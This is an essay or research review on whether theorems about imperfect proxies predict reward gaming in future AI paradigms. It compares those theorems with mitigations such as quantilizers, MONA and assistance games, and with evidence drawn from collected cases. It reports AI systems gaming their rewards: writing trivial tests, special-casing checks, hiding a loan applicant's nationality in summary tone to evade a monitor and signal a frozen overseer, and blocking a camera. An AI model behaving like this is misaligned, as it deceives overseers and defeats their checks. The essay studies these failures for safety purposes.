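Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses a related problem, in which human feedback is systematically biased in certain contexts. An oracle that flags those contexts lets a learner concentrate its questions there. If one context in a thousand has biased feedback, a learner that samples at random asks 99.9 percent of its questions elsewhere. Someone therefore has to find out where the feedback is biased, and recorded failures are an obvious place to start.

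## The assumptions compared, and which of them a successor to deep learning could violate

The theorems about imperfect proxies don't share a definition of failure. For some of them, any shortfall from the best possible result is enough, while others predict a disaster. They also need very different conditions:

| Result | What counts as failure | Optimizer | Proxy | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
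| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Proxy and true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders | No assumption | Neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward | Finite Markov decision process, rich policy set |
| Wang and Huang, Proposition 1 | Value falls short of the best achievable | Divides its effort according to reward | Gives some dimensions no reward | Finite effort, diminishing returns |
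| Karwowski and colleagues | True reward falls from its peak | Roughly follows steepest ascent | At a large enough angle to the true reward | Finite Markov decision process |
| Kwa and colleagues, Theorem 5 | Average true value ends up no better than without selection | Selects above an ever higher threshold | Heavy-tailed error, independent of true value | True value has a much lighter tail |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, exponential example | Average true value goes to its minimum | Selects above an ever higher threshold | Heavy-tailed error, largest for the worst options | True value follows an exponential distribution |
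| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 2 | True utility falls below any chosen level | Pushes the proxy to its limit | Fixed, omits a valued attribute | Shared budget, compactness, low enough floors |
| Marklund and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Average true reward falls below a safety threshold | Knows its environment and maximizes the proxy exactly | Fixed in advance, scores outcomes, carries too few bits | Values of different outcomes are unrelated, and each outcome is rarely attainable |

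Premise 2 of the substitution argument was that theorems show strong optimization of an imperfect proxy leads to gaming. None of these results derives a bad outcome from a strong optimizer and an imperfect proxy alone. Skalse and colleagues assume the least, and they conclude only that a misranked pair exists. The results that predict real damage all add assumptions about the world or the proxy's errors.

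No future theorem could prove the premise as stated either, because it has counterexamples. In the environment with three actions, the proxy was imperfect, but a perfect optimizer of it still chose the best action every time. A correct theorem needs an extra assumption that rules out such cases.

The weaker claim that any realistic system will meet the conditions of at least one row isn't a theorem, though it may well be true of many systems. Whether a system meets those conditions depends on how people build it, and designers could drop several of these assumptions on purpose.

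### A proxy that stays fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 and Marklund and colleagues' bound both concern a proxy that the designer writes once. An *assistance game* has no such proxy. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, which depends on parameters describing the human's goal. For a programming task, the parameters could be the test cases that the solution should pass. The human knows the goal, and the assistant must infer it from the human's actions. The assistant maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs about the goal, so the objective it maximizes changes as it learns.

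The boat game gives a simple example. Suppose an assistant steers the boat for a player and gives probability *p* to the player wanting points, and 1 − *p* to the player wanting a well-run race. With the same discount factor of 0.9 as before:

- always racing is worth 10 in either case;
- circling is worth 18 if the player wants points and 0 otherwise, so 18*p* on average;
- asking the player uses up one step, after which the assistant can do the right thing, so it is worth 0.9 × (18*p* + 10(1 − *p*)), or 9 + 7.2*p*.

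Asking is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.83. An agent that maximized points would never ask. But an assistant that starts out 90 percent sure that the player wants points goes to the lagoon without asking. The design therefore protects the player only if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable.

It helps even less if the truth isn't among the possibilities the assistant considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) studies an assistant whose reward function has a sign error in 10 percent of cases, without the assistant knowing about the error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) When the assistant has the faulty function, it follows the same harmful path whatever the human orders and whatever it has learned about the human's goal. In one of the games, this makes the expected reward negative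 overall.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more philosophical objection that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether they have one. If some human values can't be weighed against each other, the utility function the assistant is trying to estimate doesn't exist.

Finding the best pair of strategies also takes a lot of computation, because the human chooses actions partly to teach the assistant, and the assistant interprets them as lessons. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning this way is still intractable in real time. However, *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while most earlier experiments had around ten or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated interaction, but it compares the pair's reward with only a fraction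 of what the best joint policy would have earned. The algorithms also prescribe how the human should learn, and real users may not comply.

A simpler approach is to keep an ordinary proxy and revise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees for this approach assume that the system does not hinder people from adjusting the proxy. That is a substantial assumption about a strong optimizer, since a revision usually lowers its score on the current proxy. Maier and colleagues also describe how the objective can change without anyone deciding to revise it. A recommender's suggestions change what users do, which changes the data that the recommender learns from. This also breaks the assumption of a fixed objective, but it is not a safety measure.

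At a higher level, an assistance game still has a fixed prior and a fixed rule for interpreting human behaviour, and revision still has a fixed procedure for collecting feedback. Mistakes in these can mislead a strong optimizer much as mistakes in a proxy do. The existing proofs don't cover such mistakes, so how bad the results would be is an open question.

### A rich policy set

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimization. They list imitation learning and quantilizers among the alternatives to reward optimization.

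*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes the *quantilizer*, which starts from a base distribution over actions that people consider fairly safe, such as a model of what a human would do. It picks at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution, ranked by proxy score, rather than always taking the highest-scoring action. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so expected harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, can't grow by more than that factor.

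For example, if a human-like base distribution causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes a disaster in at most one decision in 10,000. Over 1,000 such decisions, the bound on the total risk reaches 10 percent, so the method suits occasional choices better than continuous control. The base distribution also limits the benefits. If only one in a billion solutions is good, sampling from the top 1 percent will almost never find one.

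A quantilizer selects policies in the same way as the theorems about extreme errors, except that its threshold stops rising. Strictly speaking, it doesn't remove any policies. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's exponential example, a designer who stopped at about the top 2 percent would do very well, but couldn't tell from the proxy scores that selecting much more strictly would be disastrous.

Imitation goes further by dropping the proxy for outcomes. Marklund and colleagues distinguish it from the objectives in their theorem because training to imitate human actions evaluates the actions themselves. The drawback is that much of the appeal of very capable AI is in doing things people don't know how to do. Their example is that people could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Imitation would also reproduce any gaming that people do, such as altering test scores, an example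 from Manheim and Garrabrant.

Designers could also give the system a short list of approved plans. On a finite set of policies, some useful and unhackable proxy usually exists, and Skalse and colleagues show that this can even be true of an infinite set. Suppose policy A is better than B, B is better than C, and the system can use only A itself or any random mix of B and C. A proxy that ties B with C and ranks A above both is then safe. It stops being safe if mixes of A and C are also allowed, because a mix with a very small share of A scores higher than B on the proxy but is actually worse. Small changes in what the system can do can therefore undo the guarantee. For planners that use learned world models, even a finite set doesn't ensure that an interesting safe model exists.

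### Scores that depend on outcomes

Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that the proxy scores only what happens in the end. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that avoids this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it changes ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways:

- Training considers only the reward for the current step, or the next few steps, so an action gets no credit for later rewards that it makes possible.
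- An overseer judges in advance how useful each action looks for the future, and adds this approval to the reward for that step. The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

Any long-term planning therefore has to come from the overseer. At each step the system chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval.

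In the boat game, a boat on the course earns 1 point for racing and 0 for turning off, so a fully myopic boat races even without any approval. Turning off raises the boat's score only through later circling, which myopic training ignores. A boat that started in the lagoon would circle for 2 points a step unless the overseer gave it more than 2 points of approval for leaving.

Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of gaming *multi-step*, because at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. They tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks designed to invite it:

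- **Writing tests and code.** A language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests covered whether they were valid and correct but not how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and bad code with a high measured reward. MONA had a lower measured reward and did better on held-out tests.
- **Deciding on loans.** A model summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary. The data made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, and a monitor that penalized mentions of nationality missed it. MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality.
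- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a small grid world earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then score with both. The myopic agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

In the two language model tasks, both methods received the same reward signals, so the difference came from how training used them, not from better supervision. But the tasks are small and artificial, and the researchers chose them to show the effect.

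MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that checks for the expected inputs and returns the expected outputs. The system also has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove only that it has no incentive to control later states and rewards.

The protection disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the job, and the score of its decision served as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary.

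MONA also performs worse, because it will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way because it surprised human experts. Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a learned model as the overseer. In the released results for the box-pushing task, the agent gamed the task 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary training and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time under MONA with perfect approval. With the best learned approval, Heath saw no gaming, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. An agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to game it, so the absence of gaming is weak evidence that learned approval prevents it. Heath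 trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and longer training could change both results.

### A system that pursues the proxy

The discussion so far has covered which proxy to optimize and how. A different objection is that a trained system may not be pursuing its training objective at all.

*Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2022) makes this case for reinforcement learning. Reward changes the network's parameters to make the computation that preceded it more likely, and nothing in this process requires the network to pursue reward. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a system for putting trash in a bin. The system is processing information about trash and bins when the reward arrives, so it may well learn to put trash away without learning to seek button presses.

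How much Turner's point matters for the theorems depends on what the optimizer is. If it is the training process, the point changes little. The boat ended up in the lagoon because training favoured policies that scored more points, whether or not anything inside the network represented points as a goal. Turner's point is a bigger problem for Marklund and colleagues' theorem, which assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the highest-scoring plan there, even if that plan is unlike anything in training.

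The case record doesn't show whether training reinforces a habit of making tests pass or instills a general aim of scoring well. Ghosh measured coding models after training, when passing a test no longer earned them any reward, and some still special-cased the impossible tests. Training had evidently left them with some tendency to make tests pass, but a habit and a general aim would look the same on these tasks. A more informative experiment would offer a way to raise the score that the model had never met in training.

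Maier and colleagues reach a related conclusion by another route. They give the name *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* to the belief that training produces a model that actually optimizes its stated objective, and they argue that the belief is almost certainly false. They split the shortfall into three errors, none of which can be negative:

- *approximation error*, because no network of the chosen design may be able to represent the ideal solution;
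- *estimation error*, because training uses a finite sample instead of the full range of situations the system will face;
- *optimization error*, because training stops before finding the best network of that design.

For example, an image classifier that has seen most insects against leaves may learn to look for leaves. It then fails on an insect against an unusual background, even though the stated objective was correct.

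Maier and colleagues see a system's failure to fully optimize its proxy as a further risk, not a protection against gaming. They treat the training error as one more gap between the system's behaviour and what its designers want, and expect optimization to exploit the combined gap. They call a regime in which optimizing the proxy works against the true objective a plausible default, and recommend limiting optimization.

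Their argument is in tension with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which requires an optimizer that can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. If real training always stops short, optimization error could prevent much of the harm in cases like the one with exponential costs, where most of the damage came at the very end. Estimation error is more worrying because it can make the system pursue something else entirely, as with the leaves. A forecaster relying on both arguments would need to know which kind of error dominates.

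If a system pursues a goal other than the proxy, that goal is unlikely to match the true objective exactly. The theorems could apply to that goal instead of the proxy. But nobody would have written the goal down, so its angle to the true objective or the tail of its errors would be even harder to measure.

### Errors without a limit

The most pessimistic results about extreme errors assume that the proxy's error can be arbitrarily large. The obvious remedy is to cap the reward, and Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward function prevents the outcome they call catastrophic.

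Capping the reward of each output limits how much any single output can contribute, but capping the average does not. Kwa and colleagues also consider putting the policy's *average* reward through a function that levels off, with a penalty on KL divergence. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can then get nearly all the available reward by very rarely producing outputs with enormous errors. After that, it can improve its score only by staying close to the original model, which reduces the penalty. The resulting policy has hardly any more true value than the original model.

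A cap also limits only the proxy, so the error can still be large. If an output has a true value of −1,000 and a capped reward of 10, the proxy is off by 1,010. Outputs that would score above the cap all get the same reward, so training no longer favors excellent results over good ones.

Most of the other theorems don't need large errors. The boat's points are never off by more than 2 per step, but optimizing them takes the true value to zero. Marklund and colleagues assume that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, and their theorem depends on which outcomes the proxy ranks highest, so compressing the scale doesn't help.

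A *small* limit on the error does help. If the proxy is never off by more than ε per step in either direction, the policy that maximizes it falls short of the best true value by at most 2ε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10 in the boat game. With ε = 2, the bound is 40, which guarantees nothing. To use the bound, a designer has to know that the error is small in every state, including states that nobody has seen.

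### Proposed successors

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to today's large language models. None has displaced them so far, so the comparison below covers designs, not measured behaviour. For all four designs, it is unknown whether the errors would be small or bounded.

| Proposal | Fixed proxy? | Rich policy set? | Scores outcomes? | Pursues the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's world-model planner | Largely | Yes | Yes, as predicted | Yes, explicitly |
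| Bengio's Scientist AI | Yes, accuracy | Only answers to questions | No | Not by planning |
| Silver and Sutton's experience-based agents | Partly, since users revise it | Yes | Yes | Depends on training |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Yes, in code | Yes | Mostly | Through learned estimates |

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a world-model planner, a system that predicts the results of possible action sequences and carries out the one with the lowest cost. Part of the cost is hard-wired, and another part comes from a trained module that predicts future costs. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company to develop world models.

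Of the four proposals, this one fits the theorems best. Turner's objection hardly applies, because the planner searches for low-cost plans by design. Designers could build safety rules into the cost, but a rule that the system weighs against other costs is another part of the proxy. A rule that blocks certain actions outright would shrink the policy set instead. The planner could also exploit mistakes in its world model, which do more harm the further ahead it plans.

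*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without acting in it. One component generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to work on the system.

This design violates the most assumptions. Its training rewards the accuracy of answers, not their effects, so a manipulative answer would get no extra reward for changing the world. But someone still has to act on the answers. If a user asks for the success probability of a million plans and carries out the one with the highest, the user and the system together form an optimizer whose proxy is the predicted probability.

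Something similar could happen if the system is used to block dangerous actions by AI agents, as Bengio and colleagues also suggest. Suppose it misses one harmful plan in 10,000. That rate is excellent if harmful plans come up rarely and by accident, but an agent that searches through 10,000 of them would, on average, find one that passes.

**Learning from experience.** Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own interaction with the world. A network would combine measurements such as heart rate or exam results into a reward, and user feedback would adjust how it combines them. Silver left Google DeepMind in early 2026 to found a company based on this approach.

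The user feedback partly removes the assumption of a fixed proxy. The other assumptions remain, and the long streams make multi-step gaming a greater concern, because an early action can earn credit for something that happens months later. An agent with that much time could also find that influencing what users say is easier than improving their health. MONA would forbid such delayed credit, but that credit is what makes this proposal attractive.

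**Brain-like AGI.** Byrnes expects a future system that works on the same principles as the human brain, with a large learning component and a smaller built-in component that supplies rewards. It would satisfy most of the assumptions, since programmers would code its reward function and the system would plan with a learned estimate of reward.

That estimate may differ from the reward function, so Turner's objection has some force here. Innate drives shape what people want, but not everyone pursues those drives directly. Byrnes has also suggested reward functions that respond to what the system is thinking as well as its visible behaviour, as human social instincts may do. This would weaken the assumption that rewards score only outcomes, but the designer would then have to measure the system's thoughts, probably with errors.

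### Missing proofs and competitive pressure

When a design violates a theorem's assumptions, the theorem no longer applies to it, but the design can still be unsafe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not cover a proxy that includes every valued attribute, yet such a proxy can still do harm if its weights are lopsided. Light-tailed errors, which fall outside Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 5, can also ruin the result. For most of the designs above, no theorem shows that they are safe or that they will fail.

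Another argument is that none of these escapes would last, because the market would restore strong optimization. Quantilizers, imitation and MONA all give up some performance. If a competitor's unrestricted system earned more, developers would loosen the restrictions, and users who want results would connect a Scientist AI to something that acts.

This worry is serious, and the researchers' own accounts of the drawbacks support it, but it depends on the unrestricted system looking better to whoever chooses between them. When well chosen, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for straying from a trusted policy gave better true results than unrestricted training. MONA's programs did better on the held-out tests. A customer who could see the true results would have picked the restricted system in both cases.

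A customer who could see only the proxy would have picked the other one. Competition is therefore most dangerous where gaming is hard to notice, as with the hidden nationality in the loan summaries. Where failures are obvious, it may even discourage gaming. We can't use theorems about proxies to work out how often buyers can tell the difference, because that depends on markets and products.

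## Whether the theorems make collected cases redundant

A forecaster can rarely be sure that a future system will meet the conditions of any particular theorem. Let *C* be the event that it meets the conditions of a theorem that predicts gaming, and *G* the event that it games. Then

$$P(G) = P(C)\,P(G \mid C) + \left[1-P(C)\right]P(G \mid \text{not } C)$$

The theorem gives only P(G | C), the probability of gaming if its conditions hold, which is close to 1 if those conditions are complete. The forecaster also needs the probability that the conditions hold and the probability of gaming if they don't, and past cases are evidence about both.

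If we knew that the theorems' conditions held, past cases of gaming would be redundant. Someone who has proved Pythagoras's theorem learns nothing more about right-angled triangles on flat ground by measuring them. But the proof can't establish that a particular field is flat, and a surveyor might measure some triangles there to find out.

We know the conditions for the simplified boat game because it comes with a true reward. We can work out without training a boat that maximizing points leads to the lagoon when circling earns 2 points per step. For real systems, applying the theorems that predict serious damage requires facts such as how far the omitted attributes can fall, or how the proxy's error varies with true value. These facts depend on a true objective that the designer couldn't write down, and for a successor to deep learning they also depend on a system that doesn't exist yet.

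### Three gaming paradigms and a fourth

Suppose that three paradigms have gamed, and a forecaster wants the probability that a fourth will. There are two hypotheses:

- **H1:** the theorems' conditions hold for any strong optimizer that people build, so each paradigm has a 95 percent chance of gaming.
- **H2:** whether the conditions hold varies between paradigms, and each paradigm has a 50 percent chance of gaming, independently of the others.

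Here a paradigm "games" if its systems do so regularly, not just once. The percentages are only illustrative.

If the forecaster starts with even odds between H1 and H2 and has seen no cases, the forecast that a paradigm will show gaming is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 72.5 percent. The probability that three paradigms all show gaming is 0.95³ = 0.857 under H1 and 0.5³ = 0.125 under H2, so three such cases favour H1 by about 7 to 1. They raise the probability of H1 to 87 percent and the forecast for the fourth paradigm to about 89 percent.

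Now suppose the forecaster studies the theorems first, finds their conditions very easy to meet, and therefore gives H1 a probability of 90 percent. The forecast is then 90.5 percent before the forecaster sees any cases, and the same three cases raise it to only about 94 percent.

The cases may also be less independent than H2 assumes. People wrote the objectives in all three paradigms and made similar mistakes, and many of the environments had exploitable faults. If these shared causes make gaming in all three paradigms 40 percent likely under H2, the cases favour H1 by only about 2 to 1.

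| Probability of H1 before the cases | Forecast without cases | After three independent cases | After three cases with shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 89.3% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Theory and dependence among the cases therefore both make the cases less valuable, but they become worthless only if the forecaster is certain of H1. If the forecaster is 90 percent confident in H1, independent cases still cut the chance that the fourth paradigm will be an exception, from 9.5 to 5.7 percent.

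The right-hand column also assumes that the fourth paradigm doesn't share the causes that linked the other three. If it does share them, the forecast is much higher. One way to get the 40 percent is to suppose that, under H2, there is a 73 percent chance that one coin flip decides whether all three paradigms game, and a 27 percent chance that each has its own flip. If the single flip would also decide the fourth, then once the first three have gamed, the fourth is 96 percent likely to game under H2. Starting from even odds, the overall forecast is about 95 percent instead of 81. So shared causes weaken the evidence for H1, but they can strengthen the forecast for a successor built by similar people in similar ways.

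The example also fixes the chance of gaming under H2 at 50 percent, which leaves out what cases can reveal about that chance. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent were equally likely at first, three independent cases of gaming would raise the expected rate under H2 to 80 percent. Starting from even odds, the forecast would then be about 92 percent instead of 89.

### How much a list of cases can prove

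A catalogue shows that a paradigm has gamed at least once, which is a much weaker claim than that it games regularly. If a paradigm is certain to produce at least one reported case under H1 and 90 percent likely to do so under H2, reports from three paradigms raise the 72.5 percent forecast to only about 76 percent. A measured rate of gaming is therefore far more informative than an anecdote.

Catalogues also leave out most successes, so a forecaster has to decide how far to trust them. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann work out how much a positive report should raise confidence in a hypothesis when the source of the report may be unreliable. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a *randomizer*, which gives positive reports with a fixed probability whether or not the hypothesis is true. They use the model to test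 the common view that varied evidence is better than more evidence of the same kind.

It isn't always better. Let *r* be the probability that an instrument is reliable and *a* the probability that a randomizer gives a positive report. If two positive reports concern the same prediction, getting the second from a new instrument is better only when

$$(1-r)(1-a) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Otherwise, repeating the test with the old instrument is better. A randomizer that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so a second positive report makes the instrument look reliable.

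Catalogues of gaming are on the other side of this line. People send in failures, so even an unreliable catalogue would report gaming most of the time. That puts *a* above one half, where the inequality always holds, so a new kind of evidence gives stronger support than another report from the same catalogue.

Source quality can matter more than variety, though. Suppose a catalogue has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one would classify any paradigm as gaming 80 percent of the time. If we start from even odds between H1 and H2, its reports of gaming in three paradigms raise the forecast to about 81 percent. Reports from three separate sources of the same quality raise it to about 82 percent, and fully reliable reports raise it to 89 percent.

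Bovens and Hartmann also find that a second positive report can lower confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50 percent, and each of its predictions has a 30 percent chance of coming true if the hypothesis is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. One positive report from the half-trusted catalogue raises the hypothesis to 55 percent. A second report, about a different prediction, lowers it to 53 percent because the catalogue now looks more like a source that finds gaming everywhere. This doesn't happen with H1 and H2, which make gaming much more likely. It could happen with a hypothesis about a rare kind of gaming, such as tampering with the software that runs a test.

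It is also odd to model a catalogue as a randomizer, because most of a catalogue's errors are in the same direction. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) treats unreliable sources as systematically biased instead of random. This restores the advantage of varied evidence, at least when comparing fully independent sources with fully dependent ones.

An observer needs some theory to classify a behaviour as gaming. Bovens and Hartmann find that when a hypothesis is already probable, a positive result confirms it more if the theory behind the instrument is independent of the hypothesis. A forecaster who accepts the theorems should therefore prefer cases that someone identified without using the theorems, for instance by checking whether a program's output is correct.

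### Agreement among theorems

Several theorems built on different models point towards gaming, and their agreement might seem to be further evidence for it. Population biologists have long reasoned this way. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended studying a problem with several models that share one biological assumption but make different simplifications. He summed up the approach as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and if all the models gave similar results, he called the shared result a *robust theorem*.

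A standard example is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of the average number of predators to prey is *rb/m*, where *r* is the prey's growth rate, *b* is how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring, and *m* is the predators' death rate. The pesticide lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the prey increase relative to the predators.

The same model predicts that both populations will oscillate forever. Weisberg (2005) explains in *Robustness Analysis* that these oscillations disappear if the model includes a limit on how many prey the environment can support. The result about pesticide still holds under this change and others, so it is robust, unlike the prediction of endless oscillations.

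The same test separates weak conclusions about proxies from strong ones. The conclusion that some pair of policies is misranked still holds when imperfect rewards are replaced with imperfect world models. The conclusion that extreme selection achieves nothing fails when errors are light-tailed instead of heavy-tailed, even if they remain independent of the true value. Agreement among the theorems is therefore much stronger evidence that gaming is possible than that it does serious damage.

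Even a robust theorem is conditional. Weisberg states its form as "other things being equal, if this structure is present, then this result follows". To predict anything with it, a scientist still has to argue that the structure is present and that nothing else interferes. For gaming, that means estimating P(C), the probability that both conditions hold.

#### Can agreement be evidence about the world?

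Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that models might agree because of something they have in common, and that this agreement might reveal nothing about the world. If at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. But if they are all false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement doesn't guarantee that what they imply is true.

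Levins had already given an example of misleading agreement between models. Two quite different models imply that species with a higher intrinsic growth rate have smaller average populations. But in both models a high growth rate also makes an overgrown population crash faster, which nobody had intended. Adding outside predation at a rate *p* to the simpler model can reverse the result. The population then settles at *K*(1 − *p/r*), where *K* is the number the environment can support, so a higher growth rate *r* gives a larger population.

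The seven results about proxies compared in the previous section also share an assumption, which is that a single number can represent how good a policy or outcome is. If some human values can't be weighed against each other, that assumption fails for all seven.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, reply to Orzack and Sober that a model can be false as a whole and still have true parts. They distinguish *substantial assumptions*, which describe the mechanism under study, from *tractability assumptions*, which only make the mathematics manageable. For example, Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region treats transport costs as if part of every shipment melted on the way. Later models replaced this and other tractability assumptions, and industry still clustered when transport was cheap, economies of scale were high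 and firms had strong market power. The clustering is therefore less likely to have come from the melting assumption, and an economist who already believed the substantial assumptions has more reason to believe the result.

Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that this isn't empirical confirmation in any straightforward sense, but in their reply they explain how theory alone could reasonably raise the probability of H1. Each time someone proves a result without an assumption that earlier proofs needed, more systems meet the conditions, and P(C) goes up. But P(C) can't exceed the probability of the substantial assumptions that remain, such as low floors or errors that are largest for the worst options. Orzack and Sober's objection still applies to those assumptions, because agreement among theorems isn't evidence that real proxies have these properties.

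Counting theorems also exaggerates how many separate lines of argument there are. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer critics who think that models are rarely independent enough for this kind of reasoning. The critics' concern is reasonable for theorems about proxies, since the paper on world models takes its question and one of its proofs from Skalse and colleagues, and Majka and El-Mhamdi extend El-Mhamdi's earlier work with Hoang.

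### Mechanism and correlation

Medical researchers also have to combine knowledge of how something could cause harm with evidence that harm follows it. Russo and Williamson (2007) argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that causal claims in medicine need both. Williamson restates this thesis in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, writing that researchers normally have to establish that the cause and effect are correlated in the right way and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation.

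If the same standard applies to gaming, the theorems supply only half of the evidence needed, because they show mechanism but not correlation. They describe mechanisms such as lowering an attribute the proxy omits to free resources for one it rewards. They don't establish that such a mechanism operates in a given system, or that it outweighs the ways optimization helps. The best evidence of correlation comes from controlled comparisons, such as the four pairs of language models in which the model with further training always gamed more. The catalogues are poor evidence of correlation because they leave out most of the successes.

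The collected cases are better as evidence of mechanism. With an oscilloscope, Layzell found that some evolved circuits were amplifying radio signals, so a single experiment showed *how* the proxy failed. Illari (2011) notes in *Mechanistic evidence* that "mechanistic evidence" can refer to a type of evidence or to what the evidence is about. A careful case study can therefore be evidence about a mechanism even though it isn't theory. Illari defends two weaker versions of Russo and Williamson's thesis and rejects the stronger ones, so it would be too strict to demand complete evidence of both kinds before forecasting anything.

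### From known paradigms to an unknown one

The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about applying causal findings from one population to another that may work differently. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott sets out Steel's objections to *simple induction*, which assumes that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. One objection is that the less we know, the easier it is to extrapolate, because we have fewer reasons for doubt. This objection applies to predicting that systems in the next AI paradigm will game their proxies just because systems in the last three did.

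Checking that the new population works in the same way can lead to what Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. If we knew enough about the new population to confirm the similarity, we might not need to extrapolate at all. The theorems have the same problem, because a forecaster who knew a successor system's floors, errors and optimization pressure well enough to be sure that a theorem applied could probably work out directly whether the system would game.

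Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*, comparing only the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Experimenters can't ethically give it to people, so they compared how the three species process it. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively while rats and humans do not, so rats are the better guide to its effects on humans.

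Gaming also happens in stages:

1. The designer writes a proxy that misses something.
2. The environment contains an option that exploits the mistake.
3. The search finds that option.
4. Nobody corrects the result before the system learns from it.

A forecaster could compare early prototypes of a successor with past systems at each stage. A planner with a learned world model would probably resemble a reinforcement learner at all four stages. A system trained with MONA would be more like the mouse, because its training gives no credit for later rewards, which interrupts multi-step gaming at the third stage. But prototypes can mislead. Pan and colleagues' small networks merged smoothly into traffic, and only the larger ones learned to block the ramp.

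Finding the same stages in a new system doesn't settle whether more optimization will do harm. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that Steel's formal result applies only if the mechanisms connecting cause and effect don't push in opposite directions. Optimization often violates this condition. In the boat game with 2 points for circling, it first raises the true value and then lowers it to zero. Which effect dominates in a successor depends on the optimization pressure and the details of the proxy, so someone has to measure them.

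Another difficulty is that people respond to what they learn. Steel discusses *structure-altering interventions*, which change the causal relationships a forecaster relied on. In one example that Trott quotes, an irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first this helped even the poorest villagers. Then landowners, who now had to harvest quickly, began renting machines instead of hiring labourers. Something similar may happen when developers read about gaming and train against it. Past rates would then overstate how often new systems game in familiar ways. They would also be a poor guide to unfamiliar kinds of gaming, which the training might suppress, leave alone or encourage.

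### The case for each side

The strongest reason to prefer theorems is that they can cover optimizers nobody has built. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result doesn't depend on how the search works, whereas every recorded case comes from a system much weaker than some future ones will be.

Collected cases can be falsely reassuring. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's exponential example, everyone who had optimized the proxy moderately would report success, and only theory could have revealed the danger of optimizing it harder.

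This is a good argument for taking the theorems seriously, but it isn't enough to make a forecast. The Gaussian example looks almost the same at moderate pressure, yet optimization keeps helping in that case. Both outcomes are possible in theory, so a forecaster needs evidence about how the errors behave at extreme scores to choose between them.

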